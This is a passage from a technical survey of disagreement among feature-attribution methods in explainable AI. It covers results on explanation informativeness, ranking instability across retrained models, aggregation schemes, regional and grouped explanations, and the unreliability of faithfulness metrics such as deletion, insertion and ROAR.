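Bilodeau and colleagues start from a particular question about the model, while Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) start from what the user already knows. In their paper, *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (since retitled *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*), the user knows that the model belongs to some class F, such as all decision trees, and has seen its prediction for the input x₀. The models in F that make this prediction are still possible. An explanation narrows them down to those that would also have produced the same explanation.

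Ruling out a few models isn't enough for Günther and colleagues to call an explanation informative. The remaining models must also be a less flexible group, with a strictly lower Rademacher complexity. This quantity measures how well the functions in a class can fit random labels:

R_n(F) = E [ max over f ∈ F of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

Here x₁, …, x_n are random inputs, and each σᵢ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. An "explanation" that only repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful but rules out nothing. The gradient of a decision tree rules out only slightly more. A tree's output is constant between its thresholds, so the gradient is almost always zero, which rules out only the few trees with a threshold exactly at x₀.

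SHAP draws on a much larger part of the input space than the gradient does, but a SHAP explanation of d features gives the user only d equations, while the scores depend on 2^d − 1 unknown averages of the model's output. For 20 features, that is 20 equations for more than a million unknowns.

Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP with marginal removal is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. The scores depend only on the average prediction and on the outputs at points that share at least one feature value with x₀. A deep enough tree can fit any labels at a finite set of other points, using regions small enough to exclude every point that shares a feature value with x₀. It can then set its output elsewhere to produce the required scores. The result holds even for sums of one-feature trees, where SHAP correctly recovers what each feature contributes.

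The same explanations can be informative if the model is simple. SHAP is informative if the user knows a limit on the tree's depth, because a shallow tree has too few regions to both match the scores and fit every set of labels. Bounding the model's slopes doesn't make the gradient informative unless the slopes also change slowly, because otherwise the model could turn sharply just beyond x₀.

Developers could also guarantee stability, for example that the gradient changes by no more than a stated amount within a stated distance of x₀. If the slopes are bounded, this guarantee makes the gradient informative without any assumption about how sharply the model bends elsewhere. An anchor is informative for trees of any depth if it is right for every input it covers, because it then describes a whole region, but not if it is right for only 99% of them.

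Günther and colleagues conclude that without such guarantees, "one cannot deduce any tangible information" from current local explanations. This overstates what they prove. Because SHAP satisfies completeness, anyone who has the prediction and its SHAP scores can calculate the model's average prediction exactly and rule out every model with a different average. That is information about the model in the ordinary sense, even though the remaining models can fit random labels as well as the full set could. The definition can also be too broad, because any reduction in complexity counts, however small. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet measure how informative an explanation is, or tell how smooth a model must be for its gradients to be useful in practice.

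They also consider the objection that a local explanation should only account for one decision and needn't reveal how the model behaves elsewhere. They reply that all practical methods examine the model at other inputs, so the explanation must depend on the model's behavior there. This is true, but an applicant may not care which other models would have produced the same scores. The relevant test for the applicant is whether the scores answer a question about their own case, as in the framework of Bilodeau and colleagues.

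### Rankings that change with retraining

An applicant might also want an explanation that still holds after the bank retrains its model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, show why this can be too much to ask when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated. They define three properties for a ranking of features:

- *Faithful.* It places one feature above another whenever the model's scores do.
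- *Stable.* It is the same for every model in the class, such as models trained on the same data with different random seeds.
- *Complete.* It decides the order of every pair, with no ties. This has nothing to do with scores adding up to the prediction.

By the theorem, no ranking has all three properties if, for every pair of correlated features, one feature scores higher in some model in the class and the other scores higher in another. In the earlier example of a copied feature, x₂ always equals x₁, so one training run might produce the model x₁ and another the model x₂. The two models make identical predictions on all realistic data, but marginal Shapley values rank x₁ first for one and x₂ first for the other. A stable ranking has to use the same order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them unless it ranks the features as tied.

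Caraker and colleagues verified the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof doesn't show how often training produces models that disagree in this way, so they also ran experiments. They trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed, and ranked the features by their average absolute SHAP values. In 52 of the datasets (68%), at least one pair of correlated features appeared in its less common order in more than 10% of the models. Because one pair was enough for a dataset to count, the rate was much higher for datasets with at least 20 features (93%) than for smaller ones (35%).

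Feature rankings change when features are both correlated and similarly important. In a breast cancer dataset, two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48% of comparisons. In data from a lending company, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86 but never swapped, because age was about three times as important.

This theorem has little to do with disagreement between methods. If a bank has one fixed model and an analyst has chosen one method, sorting the features by their scores gives a ranking that is faithful to that model and, unless two scores are equal, complete. Occlusion and Shapley values can still rank that model's features differently, and the theorem doesn't show which to use. It also doesn't extend the work of Bilodeau and colleagues. Caraker and colleagues misdescribe that work as a proof that completeness and linearity "cannot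 coexist", although Integrated Gradients has both properties.

The theorem does support the limited-information view when users want to learn about more than one model. In a simulation of loan decisions, Caraker and colleagues found that 43% of rejected applicants would get a different main reason depending on which of 25 similarly trained models the lender used. Each reason might be correct for its own model, but an applicant who spends a year acting on one may find that the lender has retrained the model and the main reason has changed.

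### A wrong method or a wrong question?

Defenders of the different-questions view can accept all of these theorems. In the one-feature example, 1 is the correct answer to "How much higher is the output at x = 1 than at x = 0?" But the applicant asked which way the output would move from x = 1, so they needed the gradient or another run of the model. On this reading, Bilodeau and colleagues show only that a method for dividing a difference in output among features doesn't measure local change. They advise defining the task before choosing a method, which is close to what the different-questions view recommends.

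Critics can answer that few users want the difference divided among the features. The applicant wants advice, and the doctor wants to know whether the watermark matters. Some people need shares, such as the investor who wanted to know how much of the final capital came from each asset. But when features interact, the shares also depend on a rule for dividing joint effects, and Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can use different rules. A user who has no reason to prefer one rule may have no use for either set of shares.

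Neither side can settle this with theorems, because it depends on what users ask. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who drew conclusions about local effects from complete scores, which is good evidence that some users make this mistake but not that most do. Defenders of the methods would blame the users for choosing the wrong one, but that is less convincing when the people who supply the scores present them as a guide to what would change the prediction.

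It is also unclear how often trained models are simple enough for an attribution to reveal more than the theorems guarantee. The gradient's success on some of the tables suggests that some are, but the results on images are less encouraging. Even when a model is simple enough, someone with a precise question about one feature can often answer it by running the model a few times. Attributions have a clearer advantage when there are too many features to test separately. A single backward pass through a network gives the gradient for every pixel, and the user can then test the few that look important.

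## Combining methods or changing the task until they agree

Someone who runs several attribution methods to find features worth testing may get several different shortlists. Supporters of the consensus view want to reduce this disagreement, partly because some users need a single explanation. For example, a bank that rejects an applicant needs to give one set of reasons. Each method's scores may also contain error, and averaging them partly cancels independent errors, which is why ensembles of prediction models often beat single models.

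Some researchers combine the lists of scores that different methods produce. Others change the reference data, the features or the model until the methods produce similar lists.

### The argument for averaging

Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, assume that every prediction has a true explanation. They define a method's error as the squared distance between its scores and the true ones, and show that

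average error of the methods = error of their mean + average squared distance of the methods from their mean

The last term can't be negative, so the mean is at least as accurate as the typical method, and its advantage grows as the methods disagree more. But the mean may still be less accurate than the best method.

In the fraud example, the mean of the occlusion scores (0, 0, 0.3) and the Shapley values (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) is (0.25, 0.25, 0.3). If the Shapley values are the true explanation, occlusion has a squared error of 0.5, and the average error of the two methods is 0.25. The mean has an error of 0.125, which is lower than that average but higher than the Shapley values' error of zero. If occlusion is the true explanation, the mean again has an error of 0.125, while occlusion has none.

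The averaged scores measure neither the effect of removing a feature nor its Shapley value. Feature 1 has an averaged score of 0.25, but removing it doesn't change the output. The averaged scores add up to 0.8, while the Shapley values add up to 1.3. Averaging also ranks feature 3 first, although the Shapley values rank it last.

The order depends on which methods we include. Integrated Gradients gives the same scores as Shapley values here, and adding it changes the mean to (0.33, 0.33, 0.3), so features 1 and 2 come first. If we add the gradient instead, which gives the same scores as occlusion, the mean is (0.17, 0.17, 0.3). Both additions change the mean without giving the analyst any new information about this prediction.

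Rieger and Hansen tested averaging on five networks that classify photographs. They covered the segments of each photograph in order of importance and measured how quickly the output fell. On ResNet101, the mean of five methods scored 81.1, and the best single method scored 77.8. The gain was only 0.5 points on VGG19, and on ResNet50 the mean tied with guided backpropagation at 80.9. A variant that gives less weight to regions where the methods disagree did about as well as the mean. These results show that averaging can help on this test, but they don't show that the mean is close to a true explanation.

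### Votes and weights

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, consider the median and the Kemeny–Young voting rule as alternatives to the mean. Kemeny–Young chooses the ranking that reverses the fewest pairs of features in the methods' rankings. When applied only to occlusion and Shapley values in the fraud example, the rule doesn't determine where feature 3 ranks. Adding Integrated Gradients puts it last, while adding the gradient instead puts it first.

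Bhatt and colleagues also combine explanations to pursue two aims they chose. One is low complexity, meaning that a few features get most of the credit. Averaging can increase complexity. For example, (−1, 0) and (0, 1) each credit one feature, but their mean, (−0.5, 0.5), credits both equally. They therefore search between the methods' scores for a simpler set of scores. For one image of a handwritten digit, this lowered complexity from 3.69 for the simplest single method to 3.21.

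Their other aim is low sensitivity, meaning that similar inputs get similar scores. They replace an input's Shapley values with a weighted average of its neighbours', which lowered average sensitivity on census data from 0.16 to 0.07. But a method that gave every input the same scores would have zero sensitivity, and an applicant whose case differs from similar ones may want to know about that difference.

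Other schemes treat agreement as a sign of quality. *AGREE* (Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2023) converts attribution scores to ranks and proposes giving more weight to methods that agree with the others. One of its measures of agreement checks whether cases with similar attributions under one method also have similar attributions under another. It evaluates the combined scores by using them as feature weights in a separate nearest-neighbour classifier. This tests whether the features are useful for prediction, not whether the original model relied on them.

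Pirie later replaced the agreement weights because they measured the quality of explanations only indirectly (*Towards Ensemble Explanation Strategies and Solving the Disagreement Problem in XAI*, 2025). The new weights give more weight to methods whose scores change in step with the input. In his faithfulness tests, this weighted average and the plain mean did best.

*When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) deals with methods that disagree about a feature's sign. If three methods give a feature the scores v, v and −2v, the mean is zero, even though all three scores indicate that the feature is relevant. The paper instead averages the methods' rankings and applies a penalty when the signs differ, because it treats such disagreement as a symptom of instability. But stable scores can also differ in sign when their baselines differ. In the earlier credit-rating example, the applicant with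 3 years in a job scores −4 relative to the average applicant, but 6 relative to someone with no years in a job.

### Choosing weights by a metric

The true explanation in Rieger and Hansen's argument is unknown, so nobody can check how close a combination comes to it. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, replace it with quantities they can measure. One is infidelity, a faithfulness metric that alters the input at random and checks how well the scores predict the change in output:

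infidelity = E_I [ (I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

Here I is the random alteration and φ is the list of scores. For each prediction, their software finds the non-negative weights, adding up to 1, that minimize the combined scores' infidelity, their sensitivity or the sum of the two. Because it can put all the weight on one method, the combination is, with enough samples, at least as good as the best single method on the chosen metric, which is a stronger guarantee than the one for a plain mean.

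On the ResNet18 network, the combination had an infidelity of 2.60, compared with 2.92 for the best single method. It also did best when Decker and colleagues optimised the weights by blurring pixels but tested the result by replacing pixels with zeros or the image's mean. The best weights varied greatly between photographs, often from almost 0 to almost 1 for the same method.

The metric still has to match the user's question. If we combine occlusion and Shapley values for the fraud example and the metric removes one feature at a time, the best combination is occlusion alone, which ranks feature 3 first. If the metric removes each of the seven possible sets of features equally often, the best combination is one-third occlusion and two-thirds Shapley values, which gives (0.33, 0.33, 0.3) and ranks feature 3 last. The optimiser finds the right weights for each metric, but someone has to choose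 which features the metric removes.

Optimising for low sensitivity alone can also favour a method whose heatmaps barely depend on the class, such as guided backpropagation. On VGG16, it had the lowest average sensitivity of the seven single methods that Decker and colleagues tested, 0.52 compared with 0.99 for the gradient. Decker and colleagues acknowledge that a weakness shared by all the methods could carry over into the combination, and they recommend combining a diverse set.

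### Removing the cause of disagreement

When methods disagree because features interact, averaging their results leaves the interaction in place. Three other approaches are meant to remove it, and the table shows what each would do to the fraud example.

| Approach | What changes | Scores on which occlusion and Shapley values agree |
|---|---|---|
| Split the inputs into regions | The baseline | 0, 0, 0.3, relative to a transaction that already shows the first sign |
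| Group the features | The features | 1 for the two main signs together, 0.3 for feature 3 |
| Train for agreement | The model | 0.5, 0.5, 0.3, if training makes the model linear |

In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024) compare three methods that remove features marginally but treat interactions differently. Partial dependence credits a feature only with its separate effect, SHAP adds an equal share of each interaction, and permutation importance adds each interaction in full. In the fraud example, with a zero baseline, these rules give scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 to feature 1. Laberge and colleagues prove that the three methods agree if the model has no interactions.

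They then use a decision tree to divide the data into regions with weaker interactions, and explain each region using only reference data from that region. For example, if a model returns x₀ when x₁ is at least 0, and x₂ otherwise, the tree splits the data near x₁ = 0, and the model is almost perfectly linear on each side.

For a model of bicycle rentals, permutation importance ranked "working day" second, SHAP ranked it fourth, and partial dependence gave it no importance. The trees therefore first separated working days from other days. The explanations for each region showed rentals peaking at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days.

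Smaller regions usually produce smaller scores, so even random splits reduce the measured disagreement. Laberge and colleagues therefore compared their trees with random trees and with ordinary decision trees fitted to the model's output. On 60 models trained on six datasets, their trees reduced disagreement more than either alternative, although the ordinary trees shrank the scores the most. This is good evidence that reducing interactions makes these methods agree.

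*GRANITE* can also choose regions where features are less correlated, which makes marginal and conditional removal more similar. On the bicycle data, three levels of splits left between 2% and 16% of the original disagreement, depending on the model and the pair of methods. The approach works best when the model's behaviour changes abruptly, because smooth changes may require many regions.

Regional explanations leave the model unchanged but change the group each input is compared with. If we split the fraud data by the first warning sign, occlusion and Shapley values both give the original transaction (0, 0, 0.3) relative to one that shows only that sign. These values don't explain why it scored higher than a transaction with no signs. In the other region, where the first sign is absent, the second sign adds 1, so the analyst needs both regions to see that the signs overlap. Laberge and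 colleagues accept that several regional rankings are harder to understand than one, but consider the added difficulty necessary.

*Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping* (2026) combines interacting features into groups, such as patches of pixels, and scores each group as one unit. The paper proves that interactions between groups cause the disagreement among the attribution methods it studies and among faithfulness metrics. Without these interactions, a single explanation would be best on every metric.

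For the fraud model, grouping works better than averaging. Removing the two main signs together lowers the output by 1, and removing feature 3 lowers it by 0.3, whichever we remove first. These scores add up to 1.3. The gradient is still zero for the main signs, so grouping doesn't make every method agree.

The group score doesn't show that either main sign alone would have been enough. If many features in a model interact, the groups may also have to be large. In the extreme case, a single group contains every feature, and its score is just the prediction minus the baseline prediction.

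In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues trained neural networks both to predict accurately and to make the gradient and Integrated Gradients agree. A setting λ controls how much agreement counts relative to accuracy. On housing data, the share of feature pairs that the two methods ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which the training didn't target, rose from 56% to 79%.

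On the electricity data, agreement rose while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The networks behaved more like linear models but remained more accurate than them on all three datasets. Schwarzschild and colleagues also added random features to the data to check whether the methods now agreed on meaningless scores. LIME ranked at least one of these features in its top five for 9.1% of the electricity examples, compared with 11.8% after ordinary training, so training for agreement hadn't made its scores less informative on this test.

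A developer who hasn't yet deployed a model may reasonably accept this trade-off, because the explanations will describe the model that people use. Retraining doesn't help an auditor with a model already in use, because the retrained network is a different model. For example, retraining the model to compute 0.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂ + 0.3·x₃ would make occlusion and Shapley values agree about the fraudulent transaction. But a transaction with only one main sign would score 0.5 instead of 1, so a bank that flags scores of at least 1 would miss it.

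### Is agreement evidence of correctness?

Some researchers have judged new explanation methods by how well they agree with established ones. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, argue against this practice. They compared LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two versions of SHAP on two language models and five text datasets. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two methods rank the words in the same order and −1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other. The average τ was 0.43 for an older type of network and 0.11 for DistilBERT, a small transformer.

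If agreement measured quality, at most one of these methods could be close to an ideal explanation of DistilBERT. Neely and colleagues reject this conclusion because a ranking may capture only a small part of a model's behaviour, so several different rankings could be equally faithful. They argue that without a known right answer, rank correlation shows only whether two rankings are similar.

The same argument applies to high agreement. Neely and colleagues left comparisons between a method and its SHAP version out of their averages, because similar algorithms tend to agree. One such pair, Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP, had a τ of 0.97 on a set of film reviews. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) found that LIME and a version of SHAP, which both work by altering parts of the input, agreed more than any other pair it tested.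 In tests by Krishna and colleagues, LIME and SHAP may have agreed on photographs partly because they scored the same image segments. Methods can also agree because they share a fault. For example, guided backpropagation and DeconvNet both redraw the photograph.

Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods could easily have disagreed. If two independently written programs get the same Shapley values using the same baseline and removal choice, a software fault is less likely. If partial dependence, SHAP and permutation importance agree across a dataset, the model probably has only weak interactions there. Laberge and colleagues recommend reporting all three together for this reason. They also acknowledge that their approach assumes more agreement is better, although other researchers have used disagreement to find irregularities in models and data.

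### When averaging works

*Clarity in complexity* (Mitruț, Moise et al., 2024) uses the term "Rashômon effect" both for disagreement between methods and for differences between repeated runs of one method on the same input. Averaging is much easier to defend for repeated runs, because they all estimate the same quantity.

In the fraud example, suppose ten analysts each estimate Shapley values from ten random orders of the features. Each estimate for feature 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.16. Averaging the ten estimates lowers it to 0.05, the same as if one analyst had used 100 orders. The same reasoning applies to different algorithms if they share a specification and their errors are independent and centred on zero.

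Averaging runs doesn't help if they all make the same error. For example, Integrated Gradients with too few steps gives the same wrong score every time, so the average is also that score.

Averaging across different baselines can also make sense if the analyst wants to compare an input with a mixed group. The transaction's Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) relative to one with no warning signs, and (0, 0, 0.3) relative to one that shows only the first sign. If the bank's ordinary transactions are split evenly between these two kinds, the correct Shapley values relative to that group are the average, (0.25, 0.25, 0.3). Averaging occlusion with zero-baseline Shapley values gives the same numbers, but here they describe a comparison that the analyst chose.

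## Whether faithfulness tests can settle a disagreement

Instead of averaging two attributions, an analyst could test both against the model with a faithfulness metric and keep the better one. These metrics don't require anyone to judge whether an explanation looks plausible. A neutral metric could show which of two disagreeing methods is wrong, as supporters of the hidden-error view would like. Supporters of the different-questions view doubt that any metric is neutral, because a metric that alters features requires the same choices that made the methods disagree.

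### Three metrics

Deletion replaces the features one after another, starting with the highest-ranked, and adds up the outputs along the way. Insertion starts with every feature replaced and restores them in the same order. If u₁, u₂, … are the features in order of rank, then

deletion = Σᵢ f(x with u₁, …, uᵢ replaced)

insertion = Σᵢ f(x with all features except u₁, …, uᵢ replaced)

With a good ranking, the output falls quickly as the top-ranked features are deleted and recovers quickly as they are inserted, so a low deletion score and a high insertion score are better. Infidelity, which Decker and colleagues minimised, depends on the scores φ themselves, not only their order. It is the average squared difference between I·φ, the predicted change in output for a random alteration I, and the actual change.

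All three metrics need a removal choice of their own, because something has to take the place of the altered features. Even with the same removal choice, they can conflict. The table shows three rankings for the fraud model, with zero as the replacement:

| Ranking | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 2.3 | 3.6 |

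Ranking both main warning signs first gives the best deletion score, because the output stays high until both are removed. Ranking one main sign first and feature 3 second gives the best insertion score, because the other main sign adds nothing once the first is present. That ranking has the worst possible deletion score. The Shapley ranking (1, 2, 3) beats the occlusion ranking (3, 1, 2) on both metrics, but occlusion does better on infidelity if that metric removes one feature at a time.

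### Two features and no interactions

How a test removes features can decide which attribution method scores better, even for a linear model. For example, f = 3·x₁ + x₂ outputs 7 at the input (1, 4). The gradient is (3, 1), which ranks feature 1 first, while gradient times input is (3, 4), which ranks feature 2 first.

| Alteration | Change from feature 1 | Change from feature 2 | Method with the right order |
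|---|---|---|---|
| Set the feature to zero | 3 | 4 | Gradient times input |
| Add the same noise ξ to the feature | 3ξ | ξ | Gradient |

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove two general versions of this result for linear models. When the test replaces features with zero, methods that rank features by wᵢxᵢ, the weight times the input, get the best deletion score. A feature removed early is missing from every later step, so the largest contributions should go first. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion produce this order, as does RISE, which averages the model's output over random masks that keep a given feature. When the test adds uniform noise between 0 and 1, the gradient and SmoothGrad score best. Han and colleagues saw the same pattern when they altered features with zeros and with noise.

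The second result needs a correction. Noise between 0 and 1 raises the output when the weights are positive, so the gradient's order doesn't give the lowest deletion score. In the example, adding noise to feature 1 first gives average outputs of 8.5 and then 9, a total of 17.5, while starting with feature 2 gives 7.5 and then 9, a total of 16.5. The gradient's order still changes the output fastest, so the result holds if the metric measures the size of the change.

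*Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping* has a theorem that if groups of features don't interact, one explanation is best on every faithfulness metric. The linear model in this example has no interactions, yet the two tests in the table score opposite rankings as best. The theorem can therefore hold only for metrics that remove features in compatible ways.

Infidelity also depends on the units of I. If I is the amount subtracted from each feature, the gradient has an infidelity of zero for any linear model. If I instead contains a 1 for each feature set to zero and a 0 for the rest, I·φ is the sum of the removed features' scores, and gradient times input has an infidelity of zero for any linear model. Two laboratories that define I differently could therefore report opposite results without either making a mistake.

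### Eleven ways to remove a pixel

For deep networks, nobody can work out the best method for each removal choice by hand, so Picard and colleagues computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, using over 2,000 photographs and 11 removal choices. These included adding noise, filling the pixels with a single colour, shuffling pixels and scrambling part of the image's frequency spectrum. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the removal choice, so a developer could make a favoured method look better by picking a removal choice that suits it.

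The insertion ranking was much more stable, but because of a flaw in the test. Insertion starts with an image made entirely of replacement pixels, which is unlike anything in the training data. Picard and colleagues measured how unusual each altered image was by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from highly unusual images, while most of the deletion score came from fairly normal ones. A method can therefore do well on insertion by quickly restoring something that resembles the training data, regardless of which pixels mattered in the original photograph. Even the insertion ranking was less stable on a vision transformer, a different type of network.

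Blücher and colleagues proposed the insertion score minus the deletion score as a more consistent metric, but Picard and colleagues found that its rankings also varied when they tested more removal choices.

A good replacement should remove information without making the image unnatural, and none of the 11 replacements did both well. The more information a replacement removed, the more unusual the image became. Some images made only of replacement pixels still led the network to predict a class with high confidence, so a patch that looks empty to a person may still affect the network's prediction. Realistic replacements can also fail because they may restore the information that was removed. If a network recognises a husky by the snow around it, for example, a generative model may fill the gap with snow again.

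Picard and colleagues instead search for an image that sets the activations in the network's second-to-last layer to zero. This replacement gave a better trade-off than the others, although the search isn't guaranteed to find the best image. Even with this replacement, deletion isn't neutral. In a linear model, replacing feature i with any value bᵢ changes the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ), so the test favours the ranking based on the same replacement values, however natural they look.

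### How far the metrics disagree

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, applied reliability tests from psychology to faithfulness metrics. They used 10,000 small photographs and compared four attribution methods with an edge detector, which does not use the network. Two of the metrics deleted pixels in order of relevance, one starting with the most relevant and the other with the least. A third changed one pixel at a time and correlated the drops in output with the pixels' scores.

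They first checked whether a metric ranked the methods in the same order for each photograph. Krippendorff's α is 1 if the order is always the same and 0 if it is random, and researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, or 0.37 when they excluded the edge detector. A method that scores best on average may therefore score poorly on the image an analyst needs to explain.

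The metrics also disagreed with one another. Across photographs, the correlation between the single-pixel metric and deletion of the most relevant pixels ranged from 0.00 to 0.34, depending on the attribution method. Deleting the least relevant pixels first reversed the ranking of the methods, putting the edge detector among the best and gradient times input last.

The edge detector did well because it gives low scores to large patches of plain colour, and replacing those with the average colour removes little that the network needs. Its list was partly right about the network, even though the method would have produced the same list for any network. A metric tests only the list, not how the method produced it, so analysts still need a randomisation test. Tomsett and colleagues studied only one network, and they present their results as proof that metrics can be unreliable, not that they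 always are.

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence on a much larger scale. Its benchmark, LATEC, compares 17 attribution and attention methods on photographs, 3D scans and point clouds, using 20 metrics, 11 of them for faithfulness. On photographs, occlusion came second on one faithfulness metric and sixteenth on another. For occlusion and three other methods, the metrics' rankings varied significantly less than random rankings in only about 27% of cases, counting robustness and complexity metrics as well. But the metrics agreed about some methods. LIME, for example, came ninth or lower on all 11 faithfulness metrics for photographs, which is fairly strong evidence against using that version of LIME on such images.

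Klein and colleagues recommend averaging a method's ranks over many metrics and reporting how much the ranks vary. Sarpong and Commey also advise against treating any single metric as authoritative. Reporting the variation is useful, but an average rank depends on which metrics are included, just as an average attribution depends on which methods are included.

### Faults in the metrics

Some disagreement between metrics comes from faults in the metrics. Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, compared three metrics on five tabular datasets and concluded that there was little consensus. Two of the metrics alter features. The third, bottleneck distance, compares the overall shape of a method's explanations with the shapes that other methods produce. It therefore measures similarity to other methods rather than faithfulness, and Barr and colleagues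 acknowledge that it would favour bad explanations if most of the candidates were bad. When the model was a neural network, the other two metrics chose the same top three explanations, in the same order, on every dataset, so the disagreement about the top choices came entirely from bottleneck distance.

The two metrics that alter features also have problems. Barr and colleagues took correct explanations of a logistic regression and shuffled a growing share of them between inputs, so that the set became steadily less faithful. The ablation curve worsened steadily, but the score on PGI, which measures the change in output when noise alters the top k features, didn't fall steadily. On a spam dataset, one baseline for Integrated Gradients scored best on PGI for k up to 11, another for k from 12 to 41, and a third for larger k. At one value of k, random scores even did better on PGI than Integrated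 Gradients with a median baseline.

Random scores can also do well in tests on language models. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines a metric called Soft-NS, which uses each word's attribution score as the probability of keeping it. A method with high scores keeps more words, so the model's output stays closer to the original whether or not the scores are right. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while Integrated Gradients kept 18. The random scores ranked second of eight, behind only Huang and Chan's own method.

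They corrected this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected number of words. Random scores then came last on average for both language models they tested, and no method was consistently best. On the companion metric, which removes the high-scoring words instead of keeping them, random scores still beat at least two real methods on each model after the correction. Comparing a method with random scores takes little compute, and a metric that doesn't distinguish random scores from an established method is a poor basis for choosing between two established methods.

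### Retraining the model

Unusual inputs make the results of deletion hard to interpret. If the output falls, the cause may be the lost information or simply an image unlike any in the training data. ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain, deals with this by training a new model on the altered data:

1. Compute an attribution for every training image.
2. Replace the pixels that each attribution ranks highest.
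3. Train a new model with the same structure on the altered images.
4. Measure how much its accuracy falls compared with the original model's.

ROAR replaces the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest, retrains the model on the altered images, and measures how far accuracy falls. A large fall suggests that the method found the pixels that mattered. The new model has seen replaced pixels during training, so they are no longer unfamiliar inputs. But ROAR requires a lot of computing, and Tomsett and colleagues point out that it can assess only a method as a whole, not the attribution for a single image.

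The more serious objection is that ROAR tests a different model. In the earlier example, the model is f = x₁, and x₂ is always a copy of x₁. The gradient, (1, 0), correctly shows that the model uses only x₁. If we replace x₁ in the training data and retrain, the new model can learn to use x₂ and predict just as well. ROAR would then rate x₁ as unimportant, although the original model used nothing else. The result is useful for questions about the data, such as whether a hospital could stop collecting one of two measurements, but it can't show that the gradient was wrong about the original model. Retraining can also be seen as another removal choice, since Koenen and Wright list it with setting a feature to a baseline and conditional sampling as ways of simulating the feature's absence.

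ROAD, short for Remove and Debias, is a successor that needs less computation and leaves the model unchanged. It fills each missing pixel with an estimate based on its neighbours, plus a little noise, so that the outline of the removed area reveals less information. This avoids the problem of retraining, but the results depend on how the pixels are filled in. On photographs in the LATEC benchmark, gradient times input ranked fifth of 17 methods on the deletion test and fifteenth on ROAD.

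### What could justify a metric

Chan, Kong and Liang also report, in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, that faithfulness metrics rank explanations in conflicting ways. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) compared metrics with the real fidelity of explanations for a specially built model, and concluded that the metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

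Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, draw a less pessimistic conclusion. They argue that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, and that whoever uses a metric has to complete it and justify how. They describe each metric by three parts:

- *Comparisons (ν).* The altered inputs on which the metric runs the model.
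- *Assessment (ℓ).* What counts as a good result for one altered input.
- *Aggregation (A).* How the metric combines the results, usually by averaging them.

Together these give the faithfulness of an explanation e for the input x, where s is the model's score for the output that e explains and ω is one comparison:

Faith(e; x, s) = A over ω ∼ ν of ℓ(ω; s)

For infidelity, the comparisons are the random alterations, the assessment is the negative squared error of the predicted change, and the aggregation is the mean. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight metrics in this form, and each rewritten metric ranks explanations exactly as the original does. They don't allow a metric's comparisons to depend on the model's outputs, and they leave out ROAR because it changes the model.

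The eight metrics fall into three groups. Infidelity and one other metric check whether the scores predict changes in the output. Metrics similar to deletion check whether the output depends on the top features. The rest check whether the top features are enough to produce the output, as insertion does, or whether the output stays the same when the other features change.

To show that these differences matter, Shanklin and colleagues build a model with four on/off features that outputs 20 when all are on. They compare infidelity with two metrics that use only the top two features. Sufficiency is the drop in output when only those two are kept, and comprehensiveness is the drop when only those two are removed.

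| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each metric ranks a different method first. Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible reasons for such conflicts: people may have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, they may fill in the details of a shared idea differently, or they may measure the same quantity with different errors. They favour the second explanation. A list of scores doesn't specify a claim about the model. A reader could take it as a prediction of changes, a ranking, or a choice of the most important features, and it can be accurate or inaccurate only once one of these readings is specified.

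This explains why deletion and insertion conflict in the fraud model, but it doesn't justify using Soft-NS, which rated random scores more highly because they kept more words. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that measurement error also occurs, but a user can't determine from their framework how much of a particular conflict that error causes.

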